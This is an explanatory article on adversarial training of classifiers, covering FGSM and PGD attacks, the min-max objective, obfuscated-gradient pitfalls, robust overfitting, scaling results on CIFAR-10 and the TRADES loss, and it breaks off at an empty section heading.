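# Adversarial training of safety classifiers: changing the training loss to resist small input changes

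## Classifiers, training losses and small input changes

Adversarial training is a family of methods for making a classifier harder to fool. A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as an image, an email or a program file, one of a fixed set of labels. Ordinary training adjusts the model until it labels a collection of examples well. Adversarial training also trains it to be right on inputs close to each example, including the nearby input on which it does worst. Researchers developed the method mainly on images, after finding around 2013 that accurate neural networks fail on pictures altered too slightly for a person to notice. The problem matters most for safety classifiers, which label an input or output as dangerous or acceptable and whose wrong labels can cause harm. Examples include malware detectors, medical image readers and filters for harmful text. People have a reason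 to look for mistakes in many of these classifiers.

### How a classifier learns

Most classifiers compute a score from an input $x$ and then use the score to choose a label. With two labels, +1 for "dangerous" and −1 for "acceptable", a score above zero means "dangerous". In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum. The model multiplies each feature of the input, such as the brightness of a pixel or the number of times a word occurs, by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network chains many such sums together, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The weights are the model's parameters, written $\theta$, and training means choosing them.

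The margin is the score times the true label $y$. It is positive when the classifier is right and grows as the score moves further to the correct side. A loss turns the margin into a penalty. A penalty of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise has a derivative that is useless for training, because the penalty stays flat when the weights move a little and then jumps. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) gives this as the reason it is usually replaced with cross-entropy. With two labels, cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-\text{margin}})$, which is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at 0, and 3 at −3.

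Ordinary training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss over the $n$ labelled examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

The search for parameters uses the gradient of the loss, which is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Training computes the gradient on a small batch of examples, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. Anyone who has the model can also hold the parameters fixed, compute how the loss changes with each pixel, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

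### Inputs built to fail

The average above does not include inputs that are merely close to the training examples. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces the problem back at least to 2004, when two groups of researchers showed that such inputs could fool spam filters built on linear classifiers. For neural networks, the starting point is *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a wrong label of their choosing, and they found one for every network and every sample they tried. They called the results "adversarial examples". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that the classifier gets it wrong, although its true label has not changed.

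Two of their observations have held up well. The first is that a classifier's resistance to random noise is a poor guide to its resistance to deliberate changes. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. The second is that digits altered to fool one model also fooled others, between 2% and 87% of the time depending on the pair, so an attacker may not need the target model.

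### Why small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that small input changes can flip a classifier's label because their effects add up across many features. Suppose a linear classifier labels an input "dangerous" when its score is above 0. It has 1,000 features, each with a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and a dangerous input scores 0.8. An attacker who can change each feature by at most 0.05 lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. Each change reduces the score by only 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, but all 1,000 together reduce it by 1.0, from 0.8 to −0.2, and the label changes to "acceptable".

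If the attacker instead moved each feature up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the effects would cancel. The score would typically change by about 0.03, and flipping the classification would require a random change 25 times that size. Random noise is therefore a poor test of how well a classifier resists an attacker. In general, as Goodfellow and colleagues show, the largest possible shift in the score is the budget $\varepsilon$ (the most any feature may move) times the average size of a weight times the number of features. Adding features increases this shift even though no single feature moves any further. With a budget of 0.25, their linear model's error rate in telling handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

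For a linear classifier, then, nobody has to search for the worst input. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst input is the one with the lowest margin, and the attacker's best move lowers the margin by exactly $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is the ordinary loss at that reduced margin:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ln\!\left(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)}\right) \;=\; \ln\!\left(1+e^{-\left(y\,w\cdot x \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1\right)}\right)$$

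Here $w$ is the list of weights and $\delta$ is the change to the input. The condition $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$ means that no feature changes by more than $\varepsilon$, and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. In the example that sum is 20, so the drop is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, and the loss on that input rises from 0.37 to 0.80. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) derive the same result for any convex loss that decreases as the margin grows, in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*. They also cover other ways of measuring the size of a change, and each one replaces the sum of absolute weights with a different measure of the weights' size.

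The formula shows that training a linear model on the worst case favors putting weight on a few strong features over spreading it thinly across many. A classifier with weights of ±0.2 on only ten features can score the input at 0.8, as the classifier above does, but its absolute weights sum to 2, so the same attacker can lower that score by only 0.1. This preference fits the finding of Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, that such training behaves like the lasso, a standard statistical method that sets most weights to zero. The link between robustness and penalties on the weights predates the work on neural networks. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that one popular classifier with such a penalty is equivalent to a worst-case problem. Goodfellow and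 colleagues point out that, unlike in the lasso, the penalty in worst-case training sits inside the loss, so it fades once the margin is comfortably large, whereas an ordinary penalty keeps shrinking the weights regardless.

For linear models the worst-case problem is also convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one, but it can still be slow. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, prove that for any budget and any number of training steps there is a dataset on which plain gradient descent with a constant step size remains a fixed distance from the best achievable loss. Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this slowness by designing solvers around the closed form.

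### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no such formula, but it has a gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed treating the loss as if it were linear in the neighbourhood of the input and taking the linear model's worst step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every input feature by the full budget, the largest change allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss. It requires one gradient computation. It finds the worst allowed input for a linear classifier and gives a first approximation for a neural network. With a budget of 0.25, FGSM made a small neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of that size is easy to see, but people can still read the digits without difficulty. A budget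 of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a leading network at the time, gave to a photograph of a panda.

The linear explanation has held up less well than the attack based on it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly. A network of the common type is made of many linear pieces, and the explanation requires the original and altered images to lie on the same piece. The paper reports that the path between them crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does. The idea that many small effects add up still holds as an intuition, but the results contradict the claim that a network is linear around its inputs, so a single gradient step may miss much worse inputs nearby.

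### The min-max objective

If the trouble is that the ordinary loss ignores nearby inputs, the direct remedy is to put them in the loss. This first requires deciding what counts as nearby. The perturbation set $S$ is the collection of changes that the defender assumes an attacker can make. The commonest choice for images is the one used above, every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. Others limit the total size of the change, or allow large changes to only a few pixels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the resulting objective the form that most later work uses. Over a training set it reads:

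$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x_i + \delta, y_i)$$

This objective selects the parameters that give the lowest average loss when each example has first undergone the worst allowed change. The inner maximisation, inside the sum, is the attacker's problem. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered inputs with their original labels. In practice, the program alternates between the two. For each batch, it searches for changes that raise the current model's loss, then takes one training step on the altered inputs. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) describes this as a game in which attacker and model take turns responding to each other's last move.

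If the true worst-case loss on an input is small, no change in $S$ can flip the input's label, whether the change comes from FGSM or an attack not yet invented. This guarantee is the objective's appeal, but it covers only changes in $S$ and only inputs for which someone has established the worst-case loss. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a neural network at any useful scale. Mądry and colleagues estimated it with PGD (projected gradient descent), which takes many small gradient steps where FGSM takes one large one. Any such search can only find losses at or below the true maximum, so any error makes the model look more robust than it is.

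Goodfellow and colleagues had used a milder loss three years earlier, a weighted sum of the loss on the original input and the loss on its FGSM version:

$$\alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and say they saw no need to try other values. The weighted sum includes the loss on unaltered inputs, which the min-max objective drops. Error on digits attacked with FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained with random noise of the same size instead, and error on the attacked digits was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. This suggests that almost all of the gain came from choosing the changes to increase the model's loss, rather than from added variety in the data.

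Results like these need two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack, here 82.1% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25. On digits, clean accuracy rose slightly with adversarial training, though NIST notes that it usually falls. Robust accuracy deserves more suspicion than clean accuracy because it is an upper estimate, which a stronger attack can lower. NIST describes defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, including 13 that one group of researchers broke.

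### Two things called adversarial training

The name "adversarial training" covers two practices. Strictly, it means minimising the worst-case loss over a defined perturbation set, as in the min-max objective. The looser practice is to collect inputs that fooled the model, label them correctly and add them to the training data. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses the looser sense in its glossary. NIST's definition is similar, but adds that the examples are generated repeatedly during training. The looser practice is also the only practical option when the attackers are people rewriting text, since nobody can list every rewording that keeps the meaning.

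Training on adversarial examples approximates training against the highest loss over $S$. Suppose attackers have found a few altered versions of a training input, all inside $S$. The highest loss among those few cannot exceed the highest loss over the whole of $S$, so training on them reduces a lower bound on that maximum. A more thorough search gives a closer bound. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) likewise describes adding adversarial examples built during training as a way to approximate the inner maximisation. Mądry and colleagues make the same observation about training sets filled with FGSM examples.

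The quality of the approximation depends on how the examples were found and how old they are. In the linear example, an attacker who finds only half of the useful moves lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.3. The loss on that input is 0.55, while the true worst-case loss is 0.80, and a defender who trains on it never sees the classification flip. Once the weights have changed, the old worst input is no longer the worst, so old attacks are a poor guide to new ones. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (2019) studies a version that keeps all earlier adversarial examples in the training data but also makes new ones against the current model at each round. Without the new examples, the model can learn to classify the stored ones correctly and still fail on inputs close to them.

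In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) built 1,203 altered digits, all of which their original network misclassified. After retraining with a one-step version of the min-max loss, the best network classified 80% of them correctly. Those digits had been altered to fool the original network, so Shaham and colleagues also made new attacks against each retrained network. The retrained networks were more robust than the original on this test too, which is stronger evidence that retraining helped.

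An attacker can also make changes outside $S$, which a more thorough search within $S$ would not find. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords). Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them with simple image edits, and there was no sign of gradient methods. Training a model against tiny changes to every pixel does not specifically protect it against a crude change to part of an image.

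### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A safety classifier is defined by its use. The same network, trained with the same loss function, could sort holiday photographs or screen scans for tumours, but its errors would have different consequences. A false positive is an acceptable input that the classifier flags as dangerous, which can block a legitimate program or send a healthy patient for a biopsy. A false negative is a dangerous input that it passes as acceptable, which can let malware run or leave a tumour undetected. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable inputs that the classifier flags, and the false negative rate is the share of dangerous inputs that it passes.

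Overall accuracy combines false positives and false negatives, and it is nearly useless when dangerous messages are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are dangerous. A filter that passes everything is 99.9% accurate but has a false negative rate of 100%. A filter that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest is 99.0% accurate, so it scores worse than no filter. It also raises 999 false alarms to catch 90 dangerous messages, which may be too many for a team that checks every alarm by hand. NIST notes that security detectors need very low rates of both errors, and that trying to achieve both leaves them open to attack.

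The classifier labels an input "dangerous" when its score is above a threshold, which has been zero in the examples so far. Whoever runs the classifier can move the threshold without retraining. Lowering it catches more dangerous inputs but also flags more acceptable ones, so a false negative rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. This is also true under attack, because a defence can look strong simply by flagging more inputs of every kind.

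In the linear example, lowering the threshold would be enough to defend the classifier. An attacker who stays within the budget can lower any score by at most 1.0, so a threshold of −1.0 would still flag every dangerous input that scored above zero before the attack. It would also raise a false alarm on every acceptable input that scores between −1.0 and 0, attacked or not. Adversarial training instead tries to reduce the 1.0 by looking for weights that separate the two classes but let the attacker change the score less.

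## Training on worst-case images: the CIFAR-10 experiment

Mądry and colleagues tried the min-max objective on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels. The dataset became the standard benchmark for adversarial training. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as $\varepsilon = 8/255$, about 3% of the range.

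### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of labelled images. The program adds a random change to each image, anywhere within the budget. Then it computes how the loss changes with each colour value and moves every value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. It does this seven times, each time starting from the image that the previous step produced:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\!\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

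Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value. For example, a colour value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the next two steps both go up, it moves to 107 and then 109, and the projection returns it to 108.

After the seventh step, the program makes one ordinary weight update on the altered images, using their original labels. It then discards the altered images. When the same photograph comes up again, the search starts from a new random point.

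PGD computes a new gradient after each small step, so it can adjust as the slope of the loss changes. To see how close it gets to the highest loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many altered images that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. The researchers conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find inputs with much higher loss, though they conceded that isolated ones might exist.

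### Why the gradient at the worst image should work

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although a change in the weights also changes which image is worst. The justification is Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from 1967. Suppose the loss is 2.0 on altered image A, 1.5 on altered image B, and lower on all others. The worst-case loss is 2.0. A tiny change in the weights moves both numbers slightly, but A remains the worst, so the worst-case loss changes exactly as the loss on A does. In symbols, with $\delta^*$ the worst change:

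$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;=\; \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

This equation requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights and a single, exactly known worst change. Neural networks meet neither condition. Common components such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues expected the kinks to be harmless because training will almost never land exactly on one. PGD also finds only a local maximum, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues answered that it still applies to a smaller set of perturbations in which that local maximum is the highest point. The update therefore makes progress against the altered image that PGD found, though not necessarily against the worst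 one.

Ties cause a more serious problem. Suppose images A and B tie for the highest loss, and that small changes $a$ and $b$ in two weights change the loss on A by $2a + b$ and the loss on B by $-2a + b$. A step against the gradient on A lowers the first weight by 2 units for every 1 unit off the second. That reduces the loss on A by 5 units but raises the loss on B by 3, so the worst-case loss goes up. Lowering only the second weight would have reduced both. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any worst image lowers the worst-case loss. Their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises it, which does not imply the corollary when images tie. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) published a counterexample that holds for every learning rate (the size of the weight update) in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*.

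Exact ties may be rare, but the restart experiment found many distinct images with almost the same loss. With weight updates of realistic size, a near-tie can cause the same problem as an exact one. Latorre and colleagues designed an update that takes several worst images into account, and networks trained with it on CIFAR-10 gained robustness faster early in training. But ordinary PGD training still ended up better for networks with the usual components, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The case for PGD training is therefore mostly empirical. In the original experiment, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

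### What the training achieved

Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide network in three ways and then attacked each version with full access to its weights. The figures are accuracies on the 10,000 test images.

| Training | Unaltered images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
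| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

PGD training raised robust accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8% against the strongest attack tested, but reduced clean accuracy by about 8 points, for reasons discussed in a later section. The network trained on FGSM images was more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on unaltered ones, and would have looked like the best of the three in a test that used only FGSM. It failed completely against PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that FGSM produces such a narrow range of changes that the network can learn to recognise them.

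The network's size also affected the results. In a network one-tenth as wide, PGD training reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4%, and robust accuracy was 43.7%. Some very small digit networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although they could learn the task from unaltered digits. Mądry and colleagues' explanation is that a boundary that keeps a whole box around each training image on the correct side has to be more complicated than one that separates only the images.

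An attacker without the network's weights does less well. The robust network correctly classified 64.2% of PGD images made against a separately trained copy of itself, and 86.0% of those made against a standard network.

### The cost of the search

The number of PGD steps largely determines how much compute training takes. In a forward pass, the network computes its scores for a batch. Computing the gradient for the weights takes about as much compute as two more forward passes, so an ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three. Each PGD step needs a forward pass and a gradient for the image alone, which adds the equivalent of about two. With $k$ PGD steps and the plain min-max loss, a training step thus takes the equivalent of about $2k + 3$ forward passes. With seven PGD steps, that is about 17, nearly six times the compute of an ordinary training step. The PGD steps also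 have to run one after another, since each starts from the image the last one produced.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) counted 27 forward passes for the ten-step recipe that has since become common, or nine times the compute of ordinary training. Their recipe uses TRADES, a loss with separate terms for accuracy and stability, which adds a few passes.

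Training with a single attack step takes less computation, but the model can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to PGD, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that collapsed in about half of its runs. With an added safeguard, none of four runs collapsed, and a small network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45%. In the paper's comparison, only multi-step training did better, and it took several times as much computation.

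### Defences that only hid their gradients

PGD needs a useful gradient, so a network can appear robust just because its gradient doesn't guide PGD to the images that fool it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some included operations without a usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. In each case, altered images that fool the classifier still existed, but the usual search failed to find them.

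With attacks adapted to each defence, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy for those six fell to between 0% and 9%, not counting any adversarial training added to them. Mądry's network kept 47%. The only other defence that did not hide its gradients also used a form of adversarial training, and it kept 15% against image changes about half as large. These results, from researchers trying to break the defences, were the best evidence at the time that adversarial training made networks more robust.

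Athalye and colleagues also listed signs of a faulty evaluation:

- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step one.
- An attack without access to the weights does better than one with access.
- Random guessing finds failures that the gradient search missed.
- A larger budget does not help the attacker.
- An unlimited budget does not bring accuracy down to zero, as it should for any classifier.

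Mądry's digit network failed the last two of these tests in one setting. Its training had limited how much each pixel could change. When the evaluators instead limited the total size of the change, PGD found no failures, even with changes large enough to alter the digit itself. Mądry and colleagues later reported that an attack that doesn't use gradients had shown the network to be much more brittle than the PGD results had suggested. They suspect that the network's first layer blocked the gradient, because it had learned to cut off pixel values at a threshold. The network was still more robust than a standard one.

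Adapting an attack to every new defence takes skill, and the people who propose a defence have little reason to try hard to break it. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks from 2020, leaves them fewer choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, including two versions of PGD that need no tuning and two attacks of other kinds. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under all four. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) gives two reasons for using different kinds of attack. Some attacks fail badly on some classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well. Two attacks that reduce accuracy to the same level may also succeed on different images, so using both can reduce it further.

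RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers a score when another attack reduces accuracy further. Mądry's method scores 44.04% and a standard network scores 0.0%. Some defences from 2019 and 2020 rank near the bottom, with clean accuracies around 90% and robust accuracies below 2%.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and found that longer adversarial training can make a network less robust, whereas longer training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the robust loss on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, continuing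 to train an existing robust network reduced its robust accuracy from 37.3% to 14.5%.

The original results contained a hint of this. Mądry's wide network had a training loss of 0.02 on PGD images, about fifty times lower than the narrow network's 1.11, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 2 points higher. The wide network had come close to solving the min-max problem on the training images, but little of that carried over to new ones.

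The remedy is to stop training early. Using the test images to choose when to stop would be cheating, so Rice and colleagues also chose the stopping point using 1,000 training images they had set aside. A smaller network stopped this way reached 53.1%, almost the same as its best result on the test set, 53.3%. Penalties on the weights and several ways of distorting the training images did no better than early stopping.

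This result cast doubt on three years of apparent progress from new training losses. With early stopping, the original PGD method reached 57.7% on the same test where TRADES had scored 56.6%. The TRADES score came from a network saved partway through training, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, it fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping alone could match virtually all the gains of the newer algorithms. When training stops can therefore affect a comparison of two robust training methods more than the difference between their losses.

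### More images, real and synthetic

Adding more training images was the only change that clearly improved on early stopping in those experiments. Rice and colleagues used a standard classifier to label 500,000 extra photographs and trained on those as well. Combined with early stopping, this raised the smaller network's robust accuracy to 59.8%. That fits the explanation that the network had been overfitting, since a network that sees more images has less chance to memorise them.

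Later work replaced the extra photographs with images from generative models. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. They reached a robust accuracy of 70.69% without any outside dataset, 4.58 points above the previous best. According to RobustBench, they trained this network on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the number in the original training set. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from also training the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations.

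### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved simply because nobody had used enough computing power. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack. For synthetic images as good as real ones, the formula is:

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

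$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the results ($\alpha$ here is an exponent, not a step size). A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither changes $E$.

According to the formulas, the network of Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. With the same amount of computation, a network less than a third of the size, trained on more images, reached 71.59%. A larger run, with 500 million image samples, reached 73.71% with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

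In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy levels off near 90% however large the network and the dataset become. Getting close to that would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. This is hundreds of millions of times the compute used in the best run, so the exact number is unreliable. The formulas also describe only one family of networks and one training recipe, and a better recipe could change them. Still, the forecast makes it implausible that scale alone will solve the problem.

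The attacks themselves could explain a limit of 90%. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network had misclassified. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. Assuming they would have labelled all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid, meaning that the picture no longer showed its labelled class. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. For example, an attack could make a horse stop looking like a horse within a budget of 8/255.

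The true label of such images has arguably changed, so they are not strictly adversarial examples. The perturbation set is too large for some photographs, and a classifier that keeps the original label for these images is wrong by human standards. Early results suggest that attacks during training also create such images. If so, the loss sometimes trains the network to give a wrong answer.

The human figures come from three people who knew the purpose of the study, and the attacks targeted the network rather than these people. Invalid images don't explain why the network does worse than people. Excluding invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, so the gap stays at about 17 points.

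### The record

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' 73.71% was still the best result on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at this budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July survey of the leaderboard, counted 98 robust models for this task, none from after 2024. It ranks MeanSparse first, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. MeanSparse adds a filtering step to Bartoldson and colleagues' network after training. RobustBench ranks it second because another attack lowered its score to 73.10%, so even AutoAttack, the standard suite, can overestimate robustness by a couple of points. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) also claims state-of-the-art robustness, for a model that both classifies and generates images, but that model was not on the leaderboard in April.

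Accuracy under attack has risen from Mądry's 44.04% to 73.71%. Most of the later gains came from synthetic data and computing power, and the training is still based on the min-max idea. Clean accuracy has also recovered, from 87% to almost 94%. Bunzel points out that papers on robust training rarely report what the same network would have scored with ordinary training. Across the CIFAR-10 models at this budget, the average shortfall was 7.6 points, although more than half of the comparisons used a related network because no figure existed for the exact one. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the shortfall was 17.5 points.

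## TRADES: separate loss terms for accuracy and stability

The min-max objective trains only on altered images, and the size of the budget is its only setting for how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed a loss called TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. It has one term for accuracy on the original image and another for how far an attacker can move the prediction. An adjustable weight between the two terms controls the trade-off.

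### Natural error and boundary error

Robust error is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong after the worst allowed change. Some of these inputs it gets wrong with no change at all, and their share is the natural error. The rest it gets right at first, but they lie so close to the decision boundary, where the label flips, that some allowed change carries them across. Their share is the boundary error. Making no change is always allowed, so every natural error is also a robust error, and no input belongs to both groups. Therefore:

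$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

Mądry's wide network, for example, had a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 53.0% under the PGD attack that Zhang and colleagues used, so its boundary error was about 40.3%. Three quarters of the images it misclassified under attack were ones it classified correctly when unaltered.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the split with a toy example in which the most accurate classifier is the least robust. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate in strips as wide as the attacker's budget. With a budget of 0.1, for example, numbers from 0 to 0.1 might be acceptable, those from 0.1 to 0.2 dangerous, and so on. A classifier that labels every strip correctly has a natural error of 0%. But every number is within 0.1 of a strip with the other label (0.23 can be moved to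 0.19), so the classifier's boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that labels everything dangerous has a natural error of 50%, but no attacker can change its output, so its robust error is also 50%.

The second classifier is better when judged only by robust error, but a filter that flags everything is useless. The example also arguably overstates the first classifier's robust error, because a number that moves into the next strip may have a new true label. The example proves that the two errors can conflict, and the next section considers whether they must conflict on real data.

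### From the split to a loss

Training needs a smooth substitute for each error. For natural error, it is the usual cross-entropy on the original input. For boundary error, suppose there are two labels and $f(x)$ is the score. A change from $x$ to $x'$ flips the label when the two scores have opposite signs, which makes their product negative. Take any loss $\phi$ that is never negative and is at least 1 when its argument is zero or below. Then:

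$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} \;\le\; \Pr[\text{some allowed } x' \text{ flips the label}] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\max_{x'} \phi\!\left(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the scale. The first inequality drops the condition that the classifier classified the original input correctly, which also removes the true label. The remaining term compares the classifier's predictions on the original and altered inputs, so it can also use unlabelled data, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

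The TRADES paper proves that its bound on robust error is the tightest that holds for every data distribution and every classifier. The proof assumes that there are two classes and that the worst-case input change is found exactly. In a test on handwritten 1s and 3s, the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007, but the network was over 99% accurate under attack, so there was little error to bound. For more than two classes, the paper describes its algorithm as a heuristic extension of the theory.

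In the form that most people use, the loss on one image is:

$$-\ln p_y(x) \;+\; \beta \max_{x' \in x+S} \mathrm{KL}\!\left(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\right), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{p'_k}$$

The network gives class $k$ the probability $p_k$, and $y$ is the true class. The first term is small when the network gives the true class a high probability on the original image. The second contains the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero when they are identical. The weight $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets how heavily the loss penalizes instability.

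During each training step, PGD now searches for the image with the largest divergence, whereas Mądry's version searches for the one with the highest loss on the true label. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the program adds a tiny amount of random noise before starting the search. After ten search steps, it updates the weights using both loss terms.

### One input at two values of β

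Suppose two networks, A and B, look at the same dangerous input. A gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.80 on the original, but an attacker can reduce this to 0.48, which flips the label. B starts at only 0.60, but the attacker can get it no lower than 0.55. For A, the first term is $-\ln 0.80 = 0.223$ and the divergence is:

$$0.80 \ln\frac{0.80}{0.48} + 0.20 \ln\frac{0.20}{0.52} \approx 0.218$$

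| Network | Original | Altered | Accuracy term | Divergence | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.223 | 0.218 | 0.441 | 1.528 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.511 | 0.005 | 0.516 | 0.541 |

At $\beta = 1$, A has the lower loss, even though the attack succeeds against it. At $\beta = 6$, B has the lower loss by a wide margin, although it gives the right answer a much lower probability. Raising $\beta$ favours networks whose predictions barely change, and some of them will give low-confidence or wrong predictions on ordinary inputs. A network that gave every input the same probabilities would have zero divergence. In the toy example, a very large $\beta$ leads to the classifier that labels every input dangerous.

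### The effect of β on CIFAR-10

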